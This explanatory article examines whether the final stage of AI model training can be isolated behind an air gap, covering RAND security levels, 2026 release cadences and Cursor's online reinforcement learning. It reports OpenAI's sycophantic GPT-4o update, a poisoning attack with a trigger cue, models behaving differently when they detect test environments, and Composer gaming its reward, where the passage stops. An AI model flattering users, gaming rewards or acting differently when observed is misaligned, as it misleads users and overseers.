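# Continual post-training of AI models and whether a final training stage can be isolated

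## What is the final training stage, and why isolate it?

Continual post-training is the practice of training an AI model further after its large initial run on text, in repeated rounds and often while the public is already using it. It matters for computer security because a trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. One idea for protecting the most capable models is to put only the last part of their training behind the strongest defences, when the file becomes most worth stealing. This assumes that training has a last part, with an end date and its own machines.

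### How developers make a model

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of a large network influences another, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into stages.

In pretraining, the developer trains the network on an immense amount of text and other material, much of it from the internet. The run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to be a useful assistant. During the run the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, mainly so that a hardware fault does not wipe out weeks of work. Each checkpoint is a complete model, so someone who steals one from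 the middle of the run can use it, though it will be worse than the model the developer has later.

Post-training is all the training that comes after that run. Some of it is fine-tuning on worked examples, and much of the rest is reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a scoring procedure assigns each attempt, or rollout, a numerical reward. The reward may come from a test that the code has to pass or from a second model that imitates human preferences. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

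A model usually learns most from rollouts generated by its current version. Engineers call this data on-policy, because a model's "policy" is its way of choosing what to do. On-policy data goes stale as the weights change, so the machines that generate rollouts need updated weights throughout the run. Developers can also leave the main weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. The adapter file is a small fraction of the model's size and is of little use without the model.

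At some point the developer freezes the model, meaning it picks a checkpoint and stops changing the weights. Staff evaluate that checkpoint for ability and dangerous behaviour, add software such as content filters, web access and a chat window, and copy the weights to the machines that will serve them. Serving, also called inference, means running the model to answer users' requests. In the textbook picture, it doesn't change the weights.

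Bengio and colleagues note that in practice the stages often overlap, that developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, and that fine-tuning often continues after release. They also report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used, and less from making models bigger. That shift makes the end of a model's development look more important to guard than it used to.

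### What the strongest protection costs

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from the research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed about thirty experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. RAND used the interviews to define five security levels for model weights, each based on the attacker it should stop, with Security Level 5 (SL5) the highest.

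| Level | What the system should withstand | One measure the level adds for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Storage on servers only, not on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software designed to make copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
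| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The isolated network at SL5 is air-gapped, meaning the protected system has no connection to outside networks. RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one for which someone could "plausibly" claim such resistance. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

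An air gap is a burden mainly because it makes work harder for the people behind it. At SL5, RAND would bar staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault in a live product. Its experts disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Some thought weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can contribute to the project.

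In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) named air-gapping as one possible step towards SL5. She co-leads a task force that wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 within a few years, but she thought that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that hardly any frontier engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside an isolated data centre.

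At least one public account now describes the burden of measures much milder than an air gap around a whole research operation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened its research environments after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. A new monitoring system used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitored. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of the delay came from checking the models' behaviour rather than from security work, so these figures don't directly measure the burden of isolation.

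### The case for isolating only the end

Costs like these give a developer a reason to limit isolation. They grow with the number of people, machines and months inside the boundary, and an early checkpoint is worth less to a thief than a finished one. So the developer could run pretraining, which needs enormous numbers of chips, in ordinary well-guarded data centres, then move the model behind an air gap for the last stage of training. This is a form of partial isolation, in which only one part of a model's development gets the strongest protection.

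Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for this, with a starting point, a boundary and a list of what belongs inside it. It is better treated as an argument that one can assemble from published premises.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) support the premise about value in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's approach. In setting priorities, they name the weights after post-training as an attacker's likely most immediate target, though they hold that in principle every stage deserves protection, from the training data onwards. They also note that hardware that keeps weights encrypted while in use is harder to deploy for training than for serving, because it requires bigger changes to training infrastructure and makes debugging harder. The last stage of training may therefore be harder to secure than the finished model.

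RAND cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a stolen copy. Both models are long superseded, but this gap explains why finished weights attract thieves, since they contain the result of all that spending and cost little to use. It also weakens the argument for guarding only the final stage, because if most of the computing went into pretraining, a thief who takes the base model avoids most of the training cost.

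Existing schemes grade their protection, but not by training stage. RAND grades by the attacker. OpenAI grades mainly by what the model can do. It requires its strictest safeguards for work involving Astra, which it judged might have critical cyber capabilities, and this includes both training and evaluation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the *lock down the labs* section of Situational Awareness, grades by model generation. He thinks losing GPT-4's weights hardly matters compared with losing the weights of a future human-level system, and that the algorithms behind that system need guarding years before its weights do. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts development, training and internal deployment inside the same air gap.

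Isolation also has limited value if the developer later copies the finished weights from the isolated site to servers on the internet, because it then protects them only during the final stage. RAND's benchmark for SL5 keeps weights on an isolated network "except for production use", and RAND calls for new hardware to make it possible to serve models to customers at that level. Thiergart listed whether inference could continue under SL5 as an open question. Isolating the final stage therefore makes most sense for a model that its developer keeps in-house for a while, or for one whose serving machines have similarly strong protection.

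### Theft and tampering

So far the argument has been about theft. Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which here means keeping the weights secret, from integrity, which means keeping them free of tampering. RAND's report covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights, not integrity. Later work on SL5 is broader. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists theft, malicious modification and sabotage as separate threats.

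This difference matters for partial isolation because the two aims require protection at different times. The weights can leak for as long as any copy survives, so keeping them secret requires the most protection from the end of training onwards. Tampering, however, can happen at any point before training ends. For example, an attacker might plant documents in the pretraining data that teach the model to misbehave on a certain cue. When the checkpoint reaches the isolated site months later, the damage is already in the weights, and the air gap does not remove it. Staff can test the checkpoint on arrival, but they will find only the kinds of tampering they know how to test for.

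Secrecy also depends on restricting what leaves the developer's systems, while keeping weights clean depends on inspecting what comes in. Frontier models take up terabytes, so a stolen copy is hard to hide on its way out, and a hardware limit on outgoing data can stretch the theft over a long time. A poisoned document can be very small, so size doesn't help the developer catch it on its way in.

Thiergart expects sabotage to matter more as rival countries catch up. A country with a comparable model gains little by stealing another, but it might gain a lot by slowing a competitor just as AI systems begin to do most of the research. She adds that covert sabotage with only a gradual effect at first could put a developer substantially behind before anyone noticed. If she is right, the case for isolating only the final stage gets weaker over time, because the main argument for it is secrecy.

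### Four conditions

Even for secrecy alone, the argument works only if the stage has certain properties. Whether it has them is a factual question, and the answer may vary between developers and from year to year.

1. **The stage ends.** A developer can plan an air gap for a stretch of months, staff it and then release the result. If training on the same model carries on after release, there is either no moment at which to lift the isolation or a need to bring the model back inside for every further round.

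2. **It has its own machines.** An air gap is a physical arrangement, and it needs a set of computers to go around. If the chips that do the last part of training also do other jobs, such as answering customers' requests, then isolating the stage means isolating those jobs or buying separate hardware.

3. **Little has to cross its boundary.** Something always crosses: at the least, a checkpoint goes in and a finished model comes out. A few transfers, on encrypted drives and under supervision, are manageable. The more often data, code or weights have to pass, and the larger the transfers, the more the boundary costs to run and the more openings it gives an attacker.

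4. **The checkpoint entering it is worth much less than the one leaving.** Otherwise a thief can simply steal the model the day before it goes in.

The fourth condition allows a little arithmetic. Let *V_out* be the value of the finished weights to a thief, *V_in* the value of the checkpoint that enters the isolated stage, and *C* what it would cost the thief to do the remaining training, counting delay as a cost. A thief who is able to do that training can always turn the earlier checkpoint into something like the later one, so

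*V_in* ≥ *V_out* − *C*.

Isolating the stage protects at most *C* against such a thief, however much the finished model is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the finished weights are worth $1 billion. If the rest of the training would cost the thief $50 million, the checkpoint that enters the isolated stage is already worth at least $950 million. If it would cost $700 million, the checkpoint could be worth as little as $300 million, and the air gap could protect as much as $700 million.

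*C* can be very small. Bengio and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model for about $10,000 through distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. For a thief without a stronger model to learn from, *C* includes the chips for a long reinforcement learning run, as well as tasks and scoring procedures, which do not come with the weights. *C* is lower if the thief has also stolen the tasks and scoring procedures.

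## How often are deployed models retrained?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released a new version of each of their leading models roughly every one to three months. Each release is a refresh, meaning that the developer starts serving a new set of weights on a known date and leaves the old set unchanged. The first condition for isolating the final stage is that the stage ends. Refreshes partly meet this condition because the developer freezes the weights before each one. But refreshes are now so close together that work on one may begin before the previous one has shipped, and each release gives a thief a better starting point for reproducing the next.

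### Release dates

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and *ChatGPT release notes* and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The dates of OpenAI's latest launches come from two news reports, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* for September 2026 and Rojas's (2026) *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* for November. Each row follows one line of models, meaning successive versions under one family name. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory in the table, publishes its weights for anyone to download, so theft is not a concern, but its training practice is easier to follow as a result.

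| Model line | Releases | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | Updates of January 29, March 27 and April 25, 2025 | 57, 29 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Previews of March 25, May 6 and June 5, 2025 | 42, 30 |
| DeepSeek V3 | V3-0324 (March 24, 2025), V3.1 (August 21), V3.1-Terminus (September 22), V3.2-Exp (September 29), V3.2 (December 1) | 150, 32, 7, 63 |
| Anthropic Opus | 4.7 (April 16, 2026), 4.8 (May 28), 5 (July 24), 5.5 (September 22) | 42, 57, 60 |
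| Anthropic Fable | 5 (June 9, 2026), 5.1 (September 1), 5.2 (November 9) | 84, 69 |
| OpenAI Sol | GPT-5.6 (July 9, 2026), GPT-6 (September 22), GPT-6.1 (September 29), GPT-6.2 (November 17) | 75, 7, 49 |
| OpenAI Astra | GPT-6 (September 3, 2026), GPT-6.2 (November 17) | 75 |

All but one of the 2026 intervals fall between six and twelve weeks. A developer with several model lines launches models more often than that. Anthropic launched ten models between April 16 and November 9, 2026, an average of one every 23 days, counting each Fable model and its Mythos version for vetted organisations as one. The snapshot dates the company used to put in its model names, as in the "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, suggest that it made seven models in all of 2025.

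A release with only a small change in version number can still contain a developer's most valuable weights. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. According to OpenAI figures reported by Rojas, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on one test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A thief who planned to run many copies would care about the lower cost at least as much as the higher score.

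Developers seldom retrain a deployed model in place. They train a successor and serve it alongside the old one, sometimes for a long time. Anthropic retired Opus 4 in June 2026, thirteen months after the date in its name. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but made no change at that time to its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. So at any moment a developer has several generations of weights to guard, and the newest is usually the most valuable.

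Some products change much faster than any line in the table shows. The coding company Cursor has described training on its users' interactions in a cycle of about five hours.

### Names that move and weights that don't

Counting releases by name can be misleading, because developers sometimes reassign a name to different weights or release a new product that uses weights already deployed.

Anthropic now has the strictest rule against changing a model under an existing name. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, each model name since the 4.6 generation, such as "claude-sonnet-4-6", belongs to one fixed snapshot, a published checkpoint whose weights and configuration the company doesn't change. An improved version gets a new name. For earlier models, Anthropic also offered aliases, short names such as "claude-sonnet-4-5" that point to the newest dated snapshot. Anthropic typically moved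 an alias within a week of a new snapshot's release, according to its *Models overview*.

OpenAI had a similar moving name, "chatgpt-4o-latest". Developers first got the March 2025 update to GPT-4o under that name, and OpenAI planned to release a fixed, dated version some weeks later. In May 2025, Google changed the model behind a dated name, so developers who requested the March version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview began to receive the May version instead. A name therefore doesn't reliably show whether the model behind it is fixed. Snapshot names can also lack a date, and OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists the default snapshot as "gpt-6-astra".

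Users of the ChatGPT app have less control than developers do. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from the app in March 2026, existing conversations continued with its successors. According to OpenAI, the "GPT-6" it introduced for ordinary chat in October 2026 is GPT-6 Luna on the Free and Go plans and GPT-6 Sol on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. The "Pro" reasoning option uses Astra.

Aliases that move from one model to the next matter less to someone planning an isolated site than to customers, because each model behind an alias is a fixed file with a date on which training stopped. An alias that moves every two months is therefore a series of refreshes. A rolling update would require weights that change in small steps, with no planned last step.

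Developers also alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights. They can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software sends to the model with every conversation. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. They can change how long a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI lowered that setting for GPT-5.2 Thinking twice in early 2026, and the first time it also mistakenly lowered the "Extended" level, an option visible to third parties. They can route requests to a different model, as Anthropic did when Fable 5 launched and the older Opus 4.8 answered queries on some sensitive topics. And they can put different filters around the same weights. Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so anyone who stole that model's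 weights would have the model behind both products.

A developer could make all of these changes while its training site stayed sealed. This counts in favour of isolation, because much of what users experience as constant updating requires no training.

It is hard to say what share of OpenAI's updates changed a model's weights. In its October 2025 entry for GPT-5 Instant, OpenAI stated that it had trained the model to recognise distress better. In its March 16, 2026 entry, it announced only that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasing phrases, which either new weights or a few lines of instructions could achieve. The table leaves out ambiguous entries like this one, so it may undercount OpenAI's weight changes.

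### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented refresh is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in late April 2025 and then had to withdraw. With the update, the model became sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

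OpenAI gave a longer account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reporting that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model a year earlier, each with new post-training. Engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one updated model. Post-training starts from a pretrained base model and ends with reinforcement learning, with rewards from several sources.

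The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the button feedback probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

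Testing didn't stop the release. The model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers thought before launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' positive signals, and later called this "the wrong call".

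The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. In the release note, OpenAI announced better problem-solving in technical subjects and better timing in saving memories, and described the new manner of the model as "subtle changes to the way it responds". By Sunday OpenAI could tell that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

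In a similar but smaller incident that June, OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of its o4-mini model after less than a week, when automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. The update was supposed to improve the length of the model's answers.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. It decided to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, test for sycophancy beforehand, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. These steps lengthen the last part of development and involve more people in it, some of them outside the company.

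The A/B test is part of how OpenAI decides whether a model is finished, which is awkward for an isolated final stage because the test requires the candidate weights to be on machines that answer the public. If the result is bad, the model needs more training, so the weights would leave the isolated site before anyone knows whether the stage is over. A developer could avoid this by giving up the test on real users. It could also run the test inside the isolated site, but the site's boundary would then have to let users' requests in and answers out.

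OpenAI could have withdrawn the update even with its training site sealed, because it only had to change some instructions and restore an older version of the model. The next attempt at the improvements did need training, but it could wait.

### One base, several releases

Pretraining is the long and expensive part of training, so developers have good reason to reuse a base model. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, has said that OpenAI built several later models on GPT-4o's base. OpenAI has confirmed narrower cases, describing o3-pro as having the "same underlying model" as o3, with more time to think, and GPT-5-Codex as a variant of GPT-5 for programming. Its account of the five GPT-4o updates also fits repeated post-training from a pretrained base, though it doesn't say that all five started from the same base. Updates can also make substantial changes. In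 January 2025, OpenAI moved the end date of GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024 and kept the model's name.

DeepSeek has been more explicit. When it released V3-0324 in March 2025, it said it had kept the previous December's base model and improved only the post-training. It said much the same of R1-0528, a reasoning model released in May, for which it had increased the computing power used in post-training. DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp, released in September, from a base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, which it had released a week earlier.

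Anthropic's tokenizers are a clue to how much it retrains its models between releases. A tokenizer cuts text into the fragments that a model reads. Some of the model's weights correspond to particular fragments, so a new tokenizer normally requires a lot of retraining. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, so Opus 4.7 is unlikely to be Opus 4.6 with a little extra post-training, despite the small change in version number. Fable 5 uses the same tokenizer as Opus 4.7, but this is weak evidence that they share a base, because a developer can train any number of bases with one tokenizer.

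This affects the fourth condition, that the checkpoint entering the isolated stage is worth much less than the one leaving it. A developer can reuse earlier work by going back to the same base each time, as OpenAI's description of its recipe suggests, or by continuing from the last release. If it continues from the last release, the entering checkpoint is already good enough to sell, so the condition looks hard to meet.

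The first case seems safer because the base is worth less than a finished model, but if the previous release is easier to steal than the new one, a thief can take that and train it further. The risk therefore depends on the best checkpoint that anyone can steal outside the boundary, whether or not the developer started from it.

The earlier arithmetic extends to this. Let *V_new* be the value to the thief of the new release and *V_prev* the value of the previous one. Let *C_base* be what it would cost the thief to turn the base model into something like the new release, and *C_prev* what it would cost to do so from the previous release. Then

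*V_prev* ≥ *V_new* − *C_prev*,

and if both the base and the previous release are outside the isolated site, the site protects at most the smaller of *C_base* and *C_prev*.

In the earlier invented example, a new release is worth $1 billion and reproducing its post-training from the base costs $700 million. If the thief could start only from the base, the air gap could protect up to $700 million. But if the thief could bring the previous release up to the same standard for $100 million, that release must be worth at least $900 million, and the air gap protects no more than $100 million.

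*C_prev* will vary from one release to another. A model that has been through heavy post-training can be hard to train in a new direction, and a gain that depends on secret methods may be expensive to reproduce from any starting point. The cost should be highest when a developer trains a new base for a new generation. According to Constellation Research, OpenAI said that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its site in Texas, and a few weeks of fine-tuning GPT-5.6 would not produce an equivalent model. For a point release on an old base, *C_prev* may be low. So a developer that wants to isolate only some final stages should probably choose those of new generations.

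A developer can avoid the problem by giving the previous release the same protection as the new one. But customers are using the previous release, so the developer would have to protect the serving machines as strongly as the training site. Otherwise, the isolated site protects only the new model's improvements over the previous release, and at the 2026 pace, that protection lasts about two or three months before the new weights go to the serving machines too.

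### When one run starts before the last has ended

Whether the isolated stage ever pauses depends on how long each run lasts and how often a new one starts. If a run lasts *L* weeks, from when a model enters the stage until the developer freezes the weights, and a new run starts every *R* weeks, then the developer takes on *L* weeks of work every *R* weeks. The average number of runs in progress is therefore *L*/*R*.

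Suppose the final training stage takes eight weeks and a new run starts every twelve. The isolated site is then busy for eight weeks and idle for four. During the idle weeks, the developer could in principle lift the isolation and lend the machines to other projects, but it would have to reclaim the machines and restore the isolation before the next run, which may not be worth the effort.

Now suppose the stage takes twelve weeks (*L*) and a new run starts every six (*R*). When the third run begins, the first has just finished and the second is halfway through. Two runs are always under way, so there are no idle weeks. With evenly spaced starts, idle weeks occur only if *L* is smaller than *R*.

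These figures are assumptions, because developers publish launch dates but rarely say how long the last part of training took. Launch dates give a rough idea of *R* if runs take about equally long. The four Opus releases in the table came 53 days apart on average, so a final stage of eight weeks (56 days) would keep an isolated site fully occupied with Opus alone. If each of Anthropic's ten launches needed its own eight-week stage, an average of 2.4 runs would be in progress at once. Smaller models may well need less time, which would lower that average.

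There is some direct evidence that work on successive models overlaps. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29. If 6.1 has new weights, as its better results in programming and computer use suggest, then either OpenAI trained and tested it within a week or work on it began before GPT-6 Sol came out. Both could also be checkpoints of a single run that continued after OpenAI took the first one for release. Briefly's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* quotes OpenAI executive Fidji Simo as saying at the launch of GPT-5.2, "We work on multiple iterations of models at a time."

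Defenders of isolation can answer that overlapping runs may each still have a clear end. This seems right to me, but only for a single model. Anthropic gives each model name to one fixed snapshot, so each release has a last training step, however many other models are still in training. The developer could keep a permanent isolated site, bring each model in for its final stage, freeze it and send it out, while other models stay behind.

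The developer loses the saving in time, because somebody is always working under severe restrictions at a permanent site. The site also has to be larger. Suppose a run needs 20,000 chips. Keeping two runs under way at all times then takes 40,000, and the developer can never lend them out. This may still be much cheaper than isolating pretraining as well.

The answer also assumes that the runs are separate, and OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o updates makes that doubtful. If engineers test many adjustments independently and then merge the successful ones, the run that produces the release depends on many smaller experiments, which must either happen inside the isolated site or send their results into it. Training may also end very close to the release. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the company made substantial changes in the last three to four days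 before that launch, according to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux. He didn't specify whether the changes were to the weights or to the software around them. If they were to the weights, an isolated site would have had less than a week to finish training, test the result and send it to the serving machines.

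## How does a model learn from its users' interactions?

A developer can train a model on its users' reactions by recording what they do with its output and converting this into rewards. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o's feedback buttons, but released the result as a single dated update. Cursor, whose software helps programmers write code, has described retraining two models every few hours, each time deploying the new weights to users to collect the next batch of reactions. These rolling updates are harder to reconcile with an isolated final stage than any release schedule, because the developer doesn't plan a last step.

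### Learning when to stay silent

The first of the two models, Cursor Tab, completes code. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit and may display it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Users label the data as they work by accepting or rejecting each displayed suggestion.

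Cursor wanted to stop Tab from interrupting people with bad suggestions. GitHub's competing tool, Copilot, had used a second, much simpler model to estimate from 11 features of the situation whether a suggestion was worth displaying. Cursor preferred to change Tab itself so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions.

The reward does this with very little machinery. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

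0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will make a suggestion when *p* exceeds that threshold and otherwise stay silent, without anyone having to program that rule. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the length of a suggestion, among other things.

Cursor released the resulting model in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions per request stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and users benefited almost entirely from fewer interruptions.

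Tab is an early and unusually well-described case of a language model learning from its users' interactions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), a case study from the developers of a reinforcement learning system, calls it the first success of its kind in a live service. That claim is too broad if it includes recommendation systems, which have learned from clicks for much longer.

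### Why the data has to be fresh

Tab's training relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem. In simple form,

∇*J*(θ) = E[ *R*(*s*, *a*) · ∇ log π_θ(*a* | *s*) ].

Here θ is the model's weights, *s* is the situation (the state of the user's code) and *a* is the model's action, such as showing a particular suggestion. The model takes action *a* in situation *s* with probability π_θ(*a* | *s*). *R* is the reward, and *J* is the average reward, which the developer wants to raise. The symbol ∇ means the direction in which to change the weights to increase a quantity fastest, and E means an average over the model's actions.

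For each recorded action, the training software calculates the change in the weights that would make that action more likely and multiplies it by the reward. It then averages the results. Because the calculation uses the logarithm of the action's probability, an action that the model rarely takes produces a larger change each time it appears. This exactly offsets how rarely it appears, provided that the records come from the model being trained.

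When the records come from an older version, the two no longer cancel. Suppose Tab can make either a long or a short suggestion at the same place in the code. Users accept the long one 75% of the time and the short one 65% of the time, so their average rewards under the simplified reward are 0.50 and 0.40. The current model shows the long one 80% of the time and the short one 20%. Because the long suggestion has the higher average reward, training should make the model even more likely to show it.

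For each suggestion, the formula takes its share of the records, multiplies by the reward and divides by the current model's probability of showing it. The short suggestion counts negatively, because making it more likely makes the long one less likely. With fresh records the sum is

0.8 × 0.50/0.8 − 0.2 × 0.40/0.2 = 0.50 − 0.40 = +0.10,

which correctly favours the long suggestion. Now suppose the records come from an earlier version that showed each suggestion half the time:

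0.5 × 0.50/0.8 − 0.5 × 0.40/0.2 ≈ 0.31 − 1.00 = −0.69.

The sign has flipped, so the update would steer Tab towards the worse suggestion. The short suggestion now appears in half the records but still gets the large push meant for a rare one. Collecting more old records would only make the wrong answer more precise.

A standard correction is to multiply each record by the ratio of the current model's probability to the old one's. In this example, it restores the right answer. But the ratios become erratic when the two versions differ a lot, and in a long session, the ratios for thousands of tokens are multiplied together, so a few records can outweigh all the others.

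Staleness is therefore a matter of degree, and developers accept some of it. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from spring 2026, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that in simulated training the weights may change during a rollout. He thinks this might lose a few percent in efficiency but is worth it because the chips never sit idle. Cursor has been stricter with data from real users, where the signal is noisier.

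To get fresh data from real users, the developer has to deploy the new weights. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. At its average rate, Tab would handle about 25 to 33 million requests in that time. A slow release delays only the product in an ordinary refresh, but in Cursor's loop it also stalls training, because the next step can't begin until people have used the checkpoint from the last one.

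### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, the second model, is an agent. It reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project, so there is far more to learn from its users than whether they pressed a key. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor extended the method to it. Their account dates from March 26, 2026, according to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*. The cycle runs as follows:

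1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting that leaves the choice of model to Cursor.
2. Software in the users' editors records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with that checkpoint.
3. A data pipeline converts the responses into rewards.
4. The training software calculates an adjustment to all of the model's weights and applies it.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including a set of engineering tasks called CursorBench, to make sure that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
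6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle begins again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release an improved Composer several times a day. Anthropic's Opus releases in 2026 were 53 days apart on average, which is enough time for about 250 such cycles.

Cursor trains on real sessions mainly because people are hard to simulate. Developers usually train coding models in artificial environments, where it is fairly easy to reproduce a computer that executes commands but much harder to imitate a person who gives instructions, changes their mind and loses patience. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, also says in the podcast that a model can sometimes detect that it is in an artificial environment and behave differently there. Training on real sessions removes both problems.

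Cursor's training meets the condition that the final stage ends, but only in a narrow sense. Each checkpoint is a fixed file that Cursor tests before release, so training ends every five hours. That doesn't help someone planning an air gap, because Cursor releases each checkpoint partly to collect the data for training the next one.

The training loop for any one version eventually stops, because once a successor replaces it, it has no more users and so gets no more data. *How Good is Cursor's Composer 2?* dates the first Composer to October 2025 and Composer 1.5 to February 2026, and Composer 2 followed in March. But by the time a version is replaced, the public has been using it throughout its last stage of training, and the isolation argument only works if that stage ends before the weights go anywhere else.

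The condition about value is not met either. Someone who steals one checkpoint has a model that is five hours behind the next. The thief can't repeat the missing step exactly without Cursor's users, but would have little need to, because one step improves the model so little. Air-gapping a single cycle would therefore protect almost nothing, and to isolate every cycle, the air gap would have to include a service that the public is using.

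### What the test on users showed

Cursor reports one set of results for Composer, from A/B tests of version 1.5 on users of Auto. The agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (the delay before users get a response) fell by 10.3%.

All three changes go in the right direction, and an A/B test on real work has an obvious advantage over an artificial benchmark. But the evidence is limited. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or duration, so a reader can't tell how much of a 2% change is noise, or whether it came from one cycle or many. They also don't say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. The people in the test had let Cursor choose the model, and they may differ from programmers who choose one themselves.

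A more basic problem is that the test's measures may overlap with the reward. Cursor keeps the full reward secret, but builds it from users' responses, and it would be natural to include whether edits persist and whether users send annoyed messages. If the reward includes these, the test shows that training improved the measures it was designed to improve, but not that the code got better. An edit can persist because nobody looked at it closely, and a disappointed user may close the window without complaining.

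Tab raised its acceptance rate largely by suggesting less, and Composer could likewise raise the share of its edits that persist by attempting fewer risky ones. Composer did avoid risky edits for a time. Jackson and colleagues also don't report the number of edits alongside these results.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

A model is reward hacking when it earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that arose while Composer was training on real users.

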